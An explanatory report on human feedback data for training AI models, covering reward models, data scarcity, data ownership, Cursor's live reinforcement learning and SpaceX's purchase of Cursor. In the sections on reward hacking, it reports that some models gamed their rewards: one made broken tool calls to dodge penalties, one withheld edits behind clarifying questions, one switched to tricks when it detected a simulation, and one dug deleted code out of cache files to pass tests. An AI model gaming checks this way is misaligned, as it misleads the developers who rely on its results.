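# Human feedback data for training AI models: sources, scarcity and ownership

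## What human feedback data is and why it may be scarce

Human feedback data records people's reactions to an AI model's outputs in a form that developers can use to train or test a model. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a person gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. Companies infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as keeping an edit, rejecting a suggestion or asking again. Developers of chatbots and coding tools use both kinds to shape how their models respond. Since about 2023, investors and product companies have argued that this data is becoming the scarce input in AI, now that the large developers have all trained on much the same public text.

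For example, such a record could come from a programmer using a code editor with a built-in AI model to write a function that averages a list of numbers. The model proposes dividing the sum of the list by its length. The programmer sees that this will crash on an empty list, ignores the suggestion, and types a version that checks for an empty list first. A few minutes later, the programmer asks the editor's chat panel to add the same check to the other functions in the file.

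If the editor logs everything, it now holds the code around the cursor, the proposed line, a mark that the programmer did not accept it, the line the programmer typed instead, and the chat message. All of this is interaction data, and the mark, the replacement line and the message are the feedback in it. The mark does not show why the programmer did not accept the line. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to a software library for training models, gives one rule under which the editor reports a rejection when the user does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes other edits. Under that rule, the editor could report the same rejection whether the programmer spotted a bug or stopped to answer the phone.

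### The kinds of feedback

A rating is a score for one output. Ratings are easy to store and train on, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, points out that people find it hard to reduce a complicated output to one number. Their scores vary from person to person and often fail to distinguish between two outputs of similar quality. In the extreme case, a thumbs-down, the trainer learns that someone was unhappy but not why.

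Pairwise choices avoid part of the problem. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The survey describes these choices as easier to collect than scores, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls training on them common practice. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but then reduce it to "A" or "B" for training. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the person may have picked the less wrong of two wrong answers. People also tend to prefer long answers, certain formatting, a good opening and agreement with their own views, and a trainer who sees only the choice cannot tell whether it reflects these preferences or a judgment of quality.

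Accepting or rejecting an output takes no extra effort from the user, so a widely used product collects these responses in enormous numbers. But users often give them hastily. Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, says in *Continual Learning*, a recorded Sequoia Capital talk, that users of coding agents accept nearly everything and discover the damage five commits (saved sets of changes) later. An acceptance is therefore evidence only that the output looked good enough at the time. Feedback outside coding can also be hard to interpret. *RL in Real Life*, an essay from the venture capital firm Greylock, gives the example of a user reopening a customer-service ticket, which could mean that the AI agent failed or that the user had closed the ticket by mistake.

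An edit is more informative because it contains an answer. In the example of the average, the programmer's line differs from the model's only by the missing check. A trainer can use the programmer's line as an example to imitate, or pair it with the model's line and mark it as the preferred one. Karanam distinguishes a thumbs-down or an abandoned session, which shows that something went wrong, from a correction, which also shows what would have been right. However, the log does not record why the programmer made the change. The programmer may have been following a house style, or the plan for the function may have changed. Code left unedited may be good, or the programmer may not have read it.

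Follow-up messages can explain why a user reacted as they did, but they also need the most interpretation, because an insult alone gives no more information than a thumbs-down. A trainer must also decide how widely a message applies. If one user never wants the agent to hand work to a second agent, Karanam would keep that preference in the context for that user rather than train the model on it, whereas a tool call that fails for everyone belongs in training.

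### From a judgment to a changed model

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict very large amounts of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but is an unreliable assistant, so developers shape its behaviour in post-training. They commonly start by having the model imitate good answers that people have written, and then use judgments of answers. Lambert explains that judgments are so useful because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

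People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the predicted reward. To fit it to pairwise choices, developers normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted rewards of two answers, then

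P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that the reward model gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.0. The exponent is −1, e to that power is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73. The reward model thus predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person does choose A, training widens the gap between the two rewards slightly. If the person chooses B, training pushes the gap the other way, and nearly three times as hard, because the prediction was further off.

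The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, so the numbers have no natural zero, and the top-scoring answer to a prompt can still be a poor one. The formula also treats all the judges as if they shared one scale. If 73% choose A because two groups want opposite things, the reward model learns the same gap as it would from one group whose members waver between the answers. *Bridging the Gap* acknowledges a related limit of its own framework, that a single feedback function might not capture how much people differ.

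The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Developers repeat this over many prompts, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything its judges saw. A limited set of human choices can therefore influence millions of answers that nobody reads. Developers of a product with many live users can also skip the reward model and use each acceptance or rejection as the reward, as in RLinf's guide.

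Human judgments are most useful when they concern the model's own recent output. On-policy data consists of judgments on outputs from the version of the model now in training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, use the term in this strict sense for the coding model of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. To keep their data close to on-policy, they use users' reactions to produce a new version as often as every five hours. Lambert notes a looser usage that also includes outputs from the same family of models. In both senses, on-policy data matters because each version makes its own mistakes. Older judgments may concern errors that the current model no longer makes, and they don't cover its new ones.

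The other recurring difficulty is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Lin Qiao, chief executive of the model training and hosting company Fireworks AI, gives an example in Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*. Her company asked a model to generate code with as few compilation errors as possible, and it produced no code. Feedback from real users does not remove the problem. Cursor at first discarded every example in which its model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, the model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because users who are trying to get work done notice them. They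 add that the reward has to capture what users want, which a ten-second timer does only in part.

### The stock of public text

Arguments that human feedback is scarce usually start with the supply of pretraining text. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that they had since moved the forecast to a later date, partly because developers had learned to train on the same sources several times.

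In the revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages containing roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance, and that training on this text repeatedly could multiply its effective size by up to five. That left an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in four years, which roughly matches the paper's median date of 2028 for using up the stock. The full range ran from 2026 to 2032, or a year or two earlier if developers trained models on more text than was efficient.

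Later work mostly confirms that text is scarce relative to computing power, but it also finds ways to get more out of limited text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. Its best recipe, which combines larger models with groups of models working together, performed as well as the standard recipe would with about five times more data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random words in the input during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Both teams worked with a few hundred million tokens, tens of thousands of times less than a frontier training set, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would remain at full size. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which training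 on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, after which the gains shrank quickly.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that leading researchers now say the pool of high-quality public text is exhausted. It finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data (model-generated text) can fully make up for this in pretraining, but good evidence that it helps in post-training. Companies have started to pay for private text, as Amazon did when it licensed New York Times content in May 2025. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a September essay by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that newer techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the pace of progress in 2025.

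A shortage of text does not necessarily make feedback its replacement, because a few million thumbs-downs contain very little of what a model learns from trillions of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues briefly listed training on users' messages as a possible way forward, but gave more weight to synthetic data and to learning from other kinds of data. The shortage affects demand for feedback indirectly. If pretraining yields less, developers put more effort into post-training, which needs rewards. They have done so. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the labs as focused on scaling up computing for reinforcement learning, and Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. However, much of this effort goes into verifiable rewards, which automatic checks such as unit tests compute,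 so the spending is weak evidence that human feedback in particular is scarce.

### Who says feedback is scarce

The people who make the claim most firmly tend to have a financial interest in it. Tunguz (2023), a venture capitalist, argued in *Usage as the Moat in AI* that usage data was the key advantage for AI start-ups ("moat" is investors' word for an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy). Qiao, whose company Fireworks sells training on product data, told Sequoia Capital's audience of founders that such training puts a company's taste into a model that "no one can steal". Karanam, whose start-up sells tools for learning from use, complained that agents' work and users' responses to it get "thrown away". Careerflow, which supplies human data, predicts in *Why Human Data Is the New Competitive Advantage in AI* that such data will grow "increasingly scarce and valuable".

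Their interest does not make them wrong, but their evidence is mostly examples of satisfied customers. Greylock, which is more candid than most, calls a product that learns from its users the biggest self-reinforcing moat, but reports that most of the companies it interviewed were only experimenting and that "the jury is still out". People at the frontier labs gave Greylock the opposite forecast, that the need for many specialised applications will fade as general models improve.

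As a counterexample, Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton School, told a conference in 2026 that BloombergGPT, a model trained on Bloomberg's large store of financial data, beat GPT-3 on finance tasks at its launch but fell behind newer general models within a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton. He still sees value in products whose users continually generate rewards, but in this account the most powerful version checks its own output automatically, without waiting for people.

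### Four meanings of "scarce"

These arguments run together several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One possible reason human feedback data is scarce is that few records exist, though this is hard to argue for popular products. Jackson and colleagues report that trillions of tokens pass through their coding models, and Karanam puts the output of agents in general at 100 trillion tokens. New products have few records, and Qiao advises that a company's data becomes meaningful only after the product has found its market. Records may also become scarcer as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues usually get a reaction within an hour of an edit, but they expect fewer reactions, each to a finished piece of work, once users check in only every few hours.

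A shortage of good judges is much more plausible, since few people can tell, for example, which of two proofs has a gap. Lambert reports that buyers must book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that the companies supplying them are limited by how many people they can organise. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier labs, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning experts who attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to the same article, the labs' spending on outside data of all kinds has reached billions of dollars a year. As models improve, presumably fewer people can find their mistakes in a given field. Automatic checks relieve the shortage where answers can be checked, and AI feedback, in which a model judges in place of a person,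 relieves some of it elsewhere.

Feedback also goes stale, for the same reason that on-policy data is valuable. A company can have plenty of old feedback but too little on the model it is currently training. Lambert describes contracts that deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and warns that data a team cannot use in training right away often goes to waste. Some old feedback remains useful. A programmer's correction from two years ago is still correct code if changes to the language and libraries have not broken it, but a choice between two answers from a retired model is much less useful than it was.

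Finally, a record may be scarce only in the sense that rivals cannot get it. The evidence for this is strong for human preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets that his book names come from the chipmaker Nvidia. Outsiders therefore cannot easily test what the private records are worth. Exclusivity alone is little evidence of value, because a firm may be the only holder of a large set of records that are of little use, such as a billion ten-second timeouts.

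### What it means to own a record

Qiao and Karanam spoke at an event titled "Own your intelligence," and people often say that a company owns its users' feedback. When applied to the line the programmer rejected, "own" could mean at least five things.

The company that makes the editor holds the record on its servers. This makes it technically possible to train on the record but does not give the company permission to do so.

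Permission comes from a licence, normally a term in the customer's contract, and it can be narrow. A contract may let the company process code to offer suggestions but forbid training on it, or it may set different rules for individuals and businesses. Greylock found that most companies could not share real customer data with the outside vendors who might train a model for them, and had to build artificial substitutes that did not always resemble the real accounts. Karanam proposes getting around such restrictions by generating synthetic data to match the statistical pattern of customers' records, without training on the records themselves.

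Whether the company can exclude others from using the data is a separate question. It can keep its logs secret, and trade-secret law may help if someone steals them. But copyright in the corrected line of code probably belongs to the programmer or the programmer's employer, who can show the same code to a rival's editor. Copyright also generally does not protect the fact that somebody rejected a suggestion. If the company rented its model from another developer, that developer may also be able to enforce a competing-model clause, a contract term that forbids using a model's outputs to build a rival model.

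The right to use a record does not always include the right to pass it on. A licence may bar transfer, and a promise in a privacy policy may restrict what a buyer can do after a sale. Lambert notes that data vendors' standard contracts often prohibit buyers from openly releasing the ratings they buy, so a laboratory may be allowed to train on comparisons it has paid for but not to publish them.

The programmer may have rights over personal data when the record identifies a person, as account names and chat messages often do. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people request a copy of such data, have it erased in certain circumstances, and object to some uses. These rights are not ownership in the ordinary sense, since the programmer cannot use them to sell the log, but they still apply when the record passes to another company. Data is also easier to erase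 from a database than from a model, because deleting the record does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on it.

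## How Cursor trains on accepted, rejected and edited code

The code editor Cursor has two models that learn from its users' behaviour. Tab is a small, fast autocomplete model that predicts a programmer's next change. Composer is a much larger coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor's researchers described Tab's training in September 2025 and Composer's in March 2026, and Jacob Jackson is the first author of both accounts. The editor was later renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

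### How a keypress becomes a reward

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an effort to show fewer suggestions that users don't accept, because these distract programmers. A smarter model would not be enough, because sometimes the code written so far does not contain the information needed to predict the next change. In those cases, the editor should suggest nothing.

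GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, handled this with a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, which the Tab researchers describe, the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's team preferred to train the Tab model itself to hold back weak suggestions, so that the decision could use all the model had learned about code.

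They did this through the reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Suppose that the model meets 100 similar situations in which users would accept its suggestion 40% of the time. The 40 acceptances earn 30 and the 60 rejections cost 15, so showing the suggestions earns 15 in total. If users would accept only 10% of the time, the acceptances earn 7.5, the rejections cost 22.5, and the model does better by showing nothing.

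Training for a high average reward favours versions of the model that behave as if they had estimated p, although the model never receives p as a number. The threshold is a product decision about how much interruption is tolerable, and Cursor could move it by changing the rewards. With 0.9 for an acceptance and −0.1 for a rejection, a suggestion would have a positive expected reward whenever its chance of acceptance was above 10%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Without an allowance for size, the model could presumably get as much reward for completing brackets as for completing functions.

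### Why the reactions go stale

To turn rewards into new weights, the team uses a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The method rests on a theorem that, in words, gives

gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the suggestion)

The left side is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. Cursor can estimate the right side from its logs. Each accepted suggestion pushes the weights towards making that suggestion more likely in that context, and each rejected one pushes them the other way, a third as hard in the example above. Cursor trains the Tab model directly on these user responses, without a reward model.

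However, the average on the right has to be over suggestions sampled from the current model, which is the mathematical reason for preferring on-policy data. If one version of Tab often proposes a redundant comment and the next update makes the comment rare, training on the old log again would keep correcting a mistake that the model now rarely makes. Cursor can get reactions to the new version's suggestions only by releasing it. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step, which at Tab's traffic would cover roughly 25 to 33 million requests. They contrast this with most other language model developers, who train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgments and release a new model every few months.

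Staleness is a matter of degree. In Sequoia Capital's recorded conversation *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says that Composer's simulated training tolerates some of it. The model's weights may change while a practice session is still running, so part of the session comes from a version that is minutes out of date. He says this might reduce the quality of the updates by a few percent, but that the benefit of keeping the processors busy outweighs the loss. How quickly data goes stale also depends on its use. A session can remain a useful example of how programmers work, and Cursor says that trillions of tokens of its data went into training Grok 4.5.

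The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative change and users made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. On this reading, the benefit was fewer interruptions. The accept rate is close to what the reward targets, so its rise is good evidence that the training worked but weak evidence that the code improved.

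Outsiders can copy this method more easily than they can attract as many users. RLinf's team rebuilt the training loop with an open-source editor plugin but had too few real users, so it had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score the suggestions from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved from 4.5 to 6.9, beating the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. DeepSeek-V3.1 apparently supplied both the reward and the final score, so the result shows that the small model learned to write suggestions this judge scores highly, but not whether programmers would accept more of them.

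### Composer's five-hour cycle

An agent's work is harder to score than a line of autocomplete. Dzhulgakov describes a Composer session as perhaps 50 turns, in which the model calls tools, reads the results and writes code. The user may then keep the code, rewrite it, complain or move on.

Each round of live training starts with the version of Composer that users currently have. Software in the editor records what they do, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The training program then adjusts all of the model's weights to produce a new version, which the team tests for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user, and the next round begins. Jackson and colleagues put the whole process at about five hours.

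Cursor has not published the reward itself. In the Sequoia conversation, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the live training looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about an output, but declined to discuss the reward signal further. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses to test changes to the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. One is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests that they were, while pasting in an error trace suggests that they were not. These measures resemble the ones Cursor reports for Composer, but the company does not say whether they also make up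 the reward.

The regression tests also draw on interaction data. The main one, CursorBench, consists of tasks from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Naman Jain explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces code in a finished commit back to the request that produced it, which gives the team both the request and a solution the developer kept. The requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median request length of 390 characters, against at least 1,185 in the public tests it compares, and a median solution of 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10. Cursor refreshes these tasks every few months, so a session record stays useful as a test for far longer than a user's reaction does as a reward.

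### Simulated computers and real users

Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding environments, without users. The model works on a task inside a copy of a codebase and receives a reward for the result. Simulation works well for programming because it mostly requires simulating a computer. Cursor can start a virtual machine, install a project on it, save its state halfway through a session and run it again.

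A simulated user is much harder to build. Programmers leave out of their requests what they consider obvious, and they may interrupt, change the plan or dislike a correct answer. Researchers have built models that imitate users, but Jackson and colleagues argue that these unavoidably introduce errors. Training on real sessions removes the difference between training conditions and actual use. It might also remove a problem that Cassano reports, in which the model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and switches to tricks that earn a higher reward.

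Live data contains something that simulation lacks, but several points in the Sequoia conversation cast doubt on whether it is the better way to train overall. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the training program can compare each attempt with the average of 0.75, giving a success +0.25 and a failure −0.75. This adjusts for the difficulty of the task. A live request produces only one attempt, so a good reaction might mean that the model did well, that the task was easy or that the user was generous. Jackson and colleagues describe the live signal as noisy and say that they need large batches to make progress, even with fresh data.

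Mistakes in live training also affect customers. A failed simulation wastes some processor time, but a strange answer in the product wastes a user's time and might drive them away. Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" because processors sit idle while the team waits for reactions to the latest version. Live training also cannot build a model from scratch, because people will not use a bad model and so will not provide feedback. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes its contribution will one day be large.

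### What the Composer 1.5 results show

In A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results, Cursor reported three changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay in responding) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give starting levels or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the changes are relative, and if 80% of edits previously persisted and 10% drew a dissatisfied reply, then persistence rose to about 81.8%, or one more surviving edit in every 55. Dissatisfied replies fell to about 9.7%, or one fewer in every 320 edits. Users might not notice either change on a given day, but across a large product they would add up to a lot of code.

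Cursor also gives no sample sizes or error ranges, so outsiders can't check whether chance could explain the results, though it probably doesn't. By a standard rule of thumb, a test with those same starting levels would need about 8,000 edits in each group to detect the first change reliably, and about 150,000 to detect the second. Reactions from the same user tend to be similar, which raises these numbers, but a product that collects billions of tokens in each round should reach them quickly.

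The cause of the improvement is less clear. The post attributes the results to live training but does not describe the comparison group. A clean test would compare two copies of Composer 1.5 that differed only in whether they had trained on users' reactions. If the versions also differed in other ways, such as how Cursor served them, those differences could account for some of the improvement. The latency result matters here because people may complain less when answers arrive sooner, and a model can become faster by writing less or running on better infrastructure. The published figures cannot separate these effects from the effect of better code.

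Other training seems to have contributed far more to Composer's ability, even though Cursor has more direct access to programmers' reactions than almost any other company. Cursor credited Composer 1.5 to a more than 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The next model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Cursor's technical report attributes Composer 2's performance to further pretraining on code and large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Comparing these gains with those from user feedback is rough, because a test score and a share of surviving edits are in different units.

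### Two reward hacks

Both reward hacks that Cursor describes exploited outcomes that carried no penalty. Cursor deliberately included such an outcome in Tab's reward, because showing no suggestion is sometimes right, but introduced it into Composer's live training by accident.

The first trick was to make broken tool calls on tasks that the model was likely to fail. Because the team discarded these sessions, a broken call had a reward of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earned 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt would have an expected reward of −0.6, so a broken call would be the better choice. With an 80% chance, the expected reward would be +0.6, so a real attempt would be better. The team fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting them as negative examples, so the model could no longer avoid a penalty by making a broken call.

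The second was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and code it did not write could not earn a penalty, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so it could not simply penalise them. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed, however rarely the model edited, and the editing rate would have kept falling without a fix. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable, though it has not published the new formula.

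The second case only partly supports the argument that real users make such tricks easier to catch. According to Jackson and colleagues, the warning came from a chart of how often Composer edited code, which Cursor's staff had to monitor. A single clarifying question may seem reasonable to the user who receives it, and the problem is visible only across many users. Cursor now also tests for the opposite fault. The Composer 2 report lists an evaluation of "eager editing", in which users ask questions and the model should answer without changing the code.

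Models can game automatic checks too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which an agent first deleted a feature from a codebase and the model then had to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct code it was supposed to work out for itself.

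### Acceptance as a measure of quality

Suppose Tab proposes ten lines and one is wrong. Fixing one line takes less time than typing ten, so the programmer presses Tab and then corrects the mistake. Under the simple reward above, all ten lines earn 0.75, including the wrong one. A Hacker News commenter raised this objection to Cursor's training, saying it mixes acceptances of correct code with acceptances by people who found the suggestion too much work to edit.

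For an autocomplete model this does limited harm, because the product is meant to save the programmer time and it did. The objection matters more for errors that the programmer does not notice, such as a missing security check. The programmer then accepts the code believing it is correct and leaves it in place, and training makes the same error slightly more likely. Data from more users would not fix this if nearly all of them miss the error too.

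Acceptance also depends on the user's own threshold for applying generated code, not only on how well the output fits the user's intent, according to Cursor's summary of a University of Chicago study of tens of thousands of Cursor users. Junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, and senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Each standard deviation of additional experience was associated with a rise of about 6% in the rate at which developers accepted agents' work. The study also found that experienced developers plan more before coding, so they may get better code from the agent, or they may have a lower threshold for accepting it. Acceptance data alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

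Measuring whether code persists improves on this, because the user has had time to run it. In the ten-line example, the correction would show up as one replaced line. But code can also persist because nobody has looked at it again, or disappear because the plan changed. Heule and Katz's other measure, the user's reply, is better at detecting visible failures, because a pasted error trace is very clear feedback. Neither measure is likely to catch a fault that appears only months later.

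Cursor has some evidence that users' reactions and correctness go together. In the version Jain describes, CursorBench scores whether solutions are correct. He reports that its rankings of models match the rankings from live use more closely than those of public benchmarks do. He also says that Cursor checks whether several signals move consistently, because some output satisfies an automatic grader but feels worse to the developer using it. The match in rankings suggests that the average reaction to a model is informative about its quality, but an individual acceptance may not be, and training uses individual acceptances. A more direct check would count how many accepted suggestions later failed a test or caused a bug. Neither of Cursor's accounts of live training includes such a count.

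Another option is to ask users directly. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, proposes a method called PULSE, which collects users' ratings of coding agents and trains a model to predict satisfaction where ratings are missing. Ratings avoid the need to guess what a keypress meant, but they measure satisfaction rather than correctness. Cursor's use of two stages of training therefore seems sensible. The simulated training rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. The live training then adjusts the model, which can already program, to suit what people want to work with.

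### Longer tasks and fewer judgments

This approach worked with short interactions. Jackson and colleagues expect users' judgments to become rarer but clearer as agents work in the background for longer, since each judgment will concern a finished result. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would further divide the available judgments among those versions.

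If an agent makes 300 decisions and the user rejects the result, the rejection does not show which decision was at fault. Cassano says this problem, known as credit assignment, gets harder as tasks get longer. To address it, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with feedback at the point of the mistake. For example, when the model calls a tool that does not exist, the training program inserts a short hint listing the available tools and checks how the hint changes the model's choices. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to make those choices without the hint. Cursor used the technique on faults ranging from coding style to communication, and also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. The Composer 2.5 announcement does not mention live user feedback, and Cursor has not published results for live training on long tasks.

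Meanwhile, the tasks have become longer. In September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* presented a feature that tracks work over months, hands parts of it to thousands of agents and does recurring jobs without a prompt. Feedback on such long projects will arrive late and rarely. With a new version every five hours, a 30-day project could outlast 144 versions of the model, and the user's verdict at the end would mostly concern versions that Cursor had already replaced. Cassano said his team was still shortening the cycle to make training stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it again to match the tasks. With a longer cycle, more of the feedback would concern the current version, but the model would learn from its users less often.

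## SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and the dispute over its data

In 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought Cursor for $60 billion, which gave it Cursor's records of programmers at work. SpaceX had taken over the AI developer xAI and its Grok models in February of that year, and it told investors that it expected Cursor's data to improve Grok. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it did not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms.

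### The terms of the deal

SpaceX and Cursor announced their arrangement on April 21. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, describes two contracts. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX supplied Cursor with processors, and the companies worked together to improve existing models, including Grok, and possibly develop new ones. Under the option agreement, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion, payable in its own shares after the listing. SpaceX would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" if it gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the agreement over a serious breach by SpaceX.

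SpaceX had access to Cursor's data before it had to decide whether to buy the company. In July, Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, released Grok 4.5, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). SpaceX had trained this major model on Cursor's data. By the time of the release, SpaceX had said that it would use its option to buy Cursor, but the purchase did not close until August 14.

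### What went into Grok 4.5

Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering both existing software and developers' exchanges with agents. It does not break the figure down, so the tokens could come from code that an agent read, the output of commands it ran, text that a model wrote, users' prompts or users' reactions. Cursor also does not say what share of the whole training set they made up.

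User reactions probably made up a very small part of the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average session contains 50,000 tokens, mostly code and command output, and one clear sign of whether the user was satisfied. Two trillion tokens would then contain 40 million such signs. A model could still learn from the rest how programmers and agents work, but most of it would resemble pretraining text more than human feedback.

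Outsiders also can't tell how much the Cursor data improved the model, because Cursor and SpaceXAI made several other changes at the same time. They used a broader mix of training data than for Composer 2.5, adding science and engineering problems, research papers and other office work. They also used reinforcement learning on tasks that AI agents helped build. An engineer specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, then large groups of agents built, tested and refined the environment where the model would practise. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The rewards came from automatic checks, so this part of the training could have improved the model without using any reactions from users.

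Cursor reports no comparison between Grok 4.5 and an otherwise identical model trained without Cursor's data. CursorBench, its collection of tasks from real sessions, might have given some indication of the data's effect, but the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size, so Cursor left CursorBench out of the published results. It has removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

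### How much of the price was for data

The best evidence that SpaceX wanted the data is its prospectus, since a company can be liable for misleading investors in one. SpaceX wrote that coding produces "context-rich, verifiable data" and that Cursor's records of prompts, repeated attempts and design decisions were valuable. However, it said only that it expected Grok to improve, and it gave other reasons for the purchase in the same passage. It said that programmers' constant use of AI would create steady demand for computing and that Cursor's editor would bring SpaceX's models to more developers.

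The $60 billion price was high for a company of Cursor's size. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts it at 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue of $2 billion. Cursor had more than 1 million daily users, so SpaceX was offering up to $60,000 for each. By the time SpaceX said it would go ahead, annualized revenue had reached about $2.6 billion, according to Barchart's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion deal*, which lowered the multiple to 23. A buyer might pay that much for valuable data, but also for a business growing this fast.

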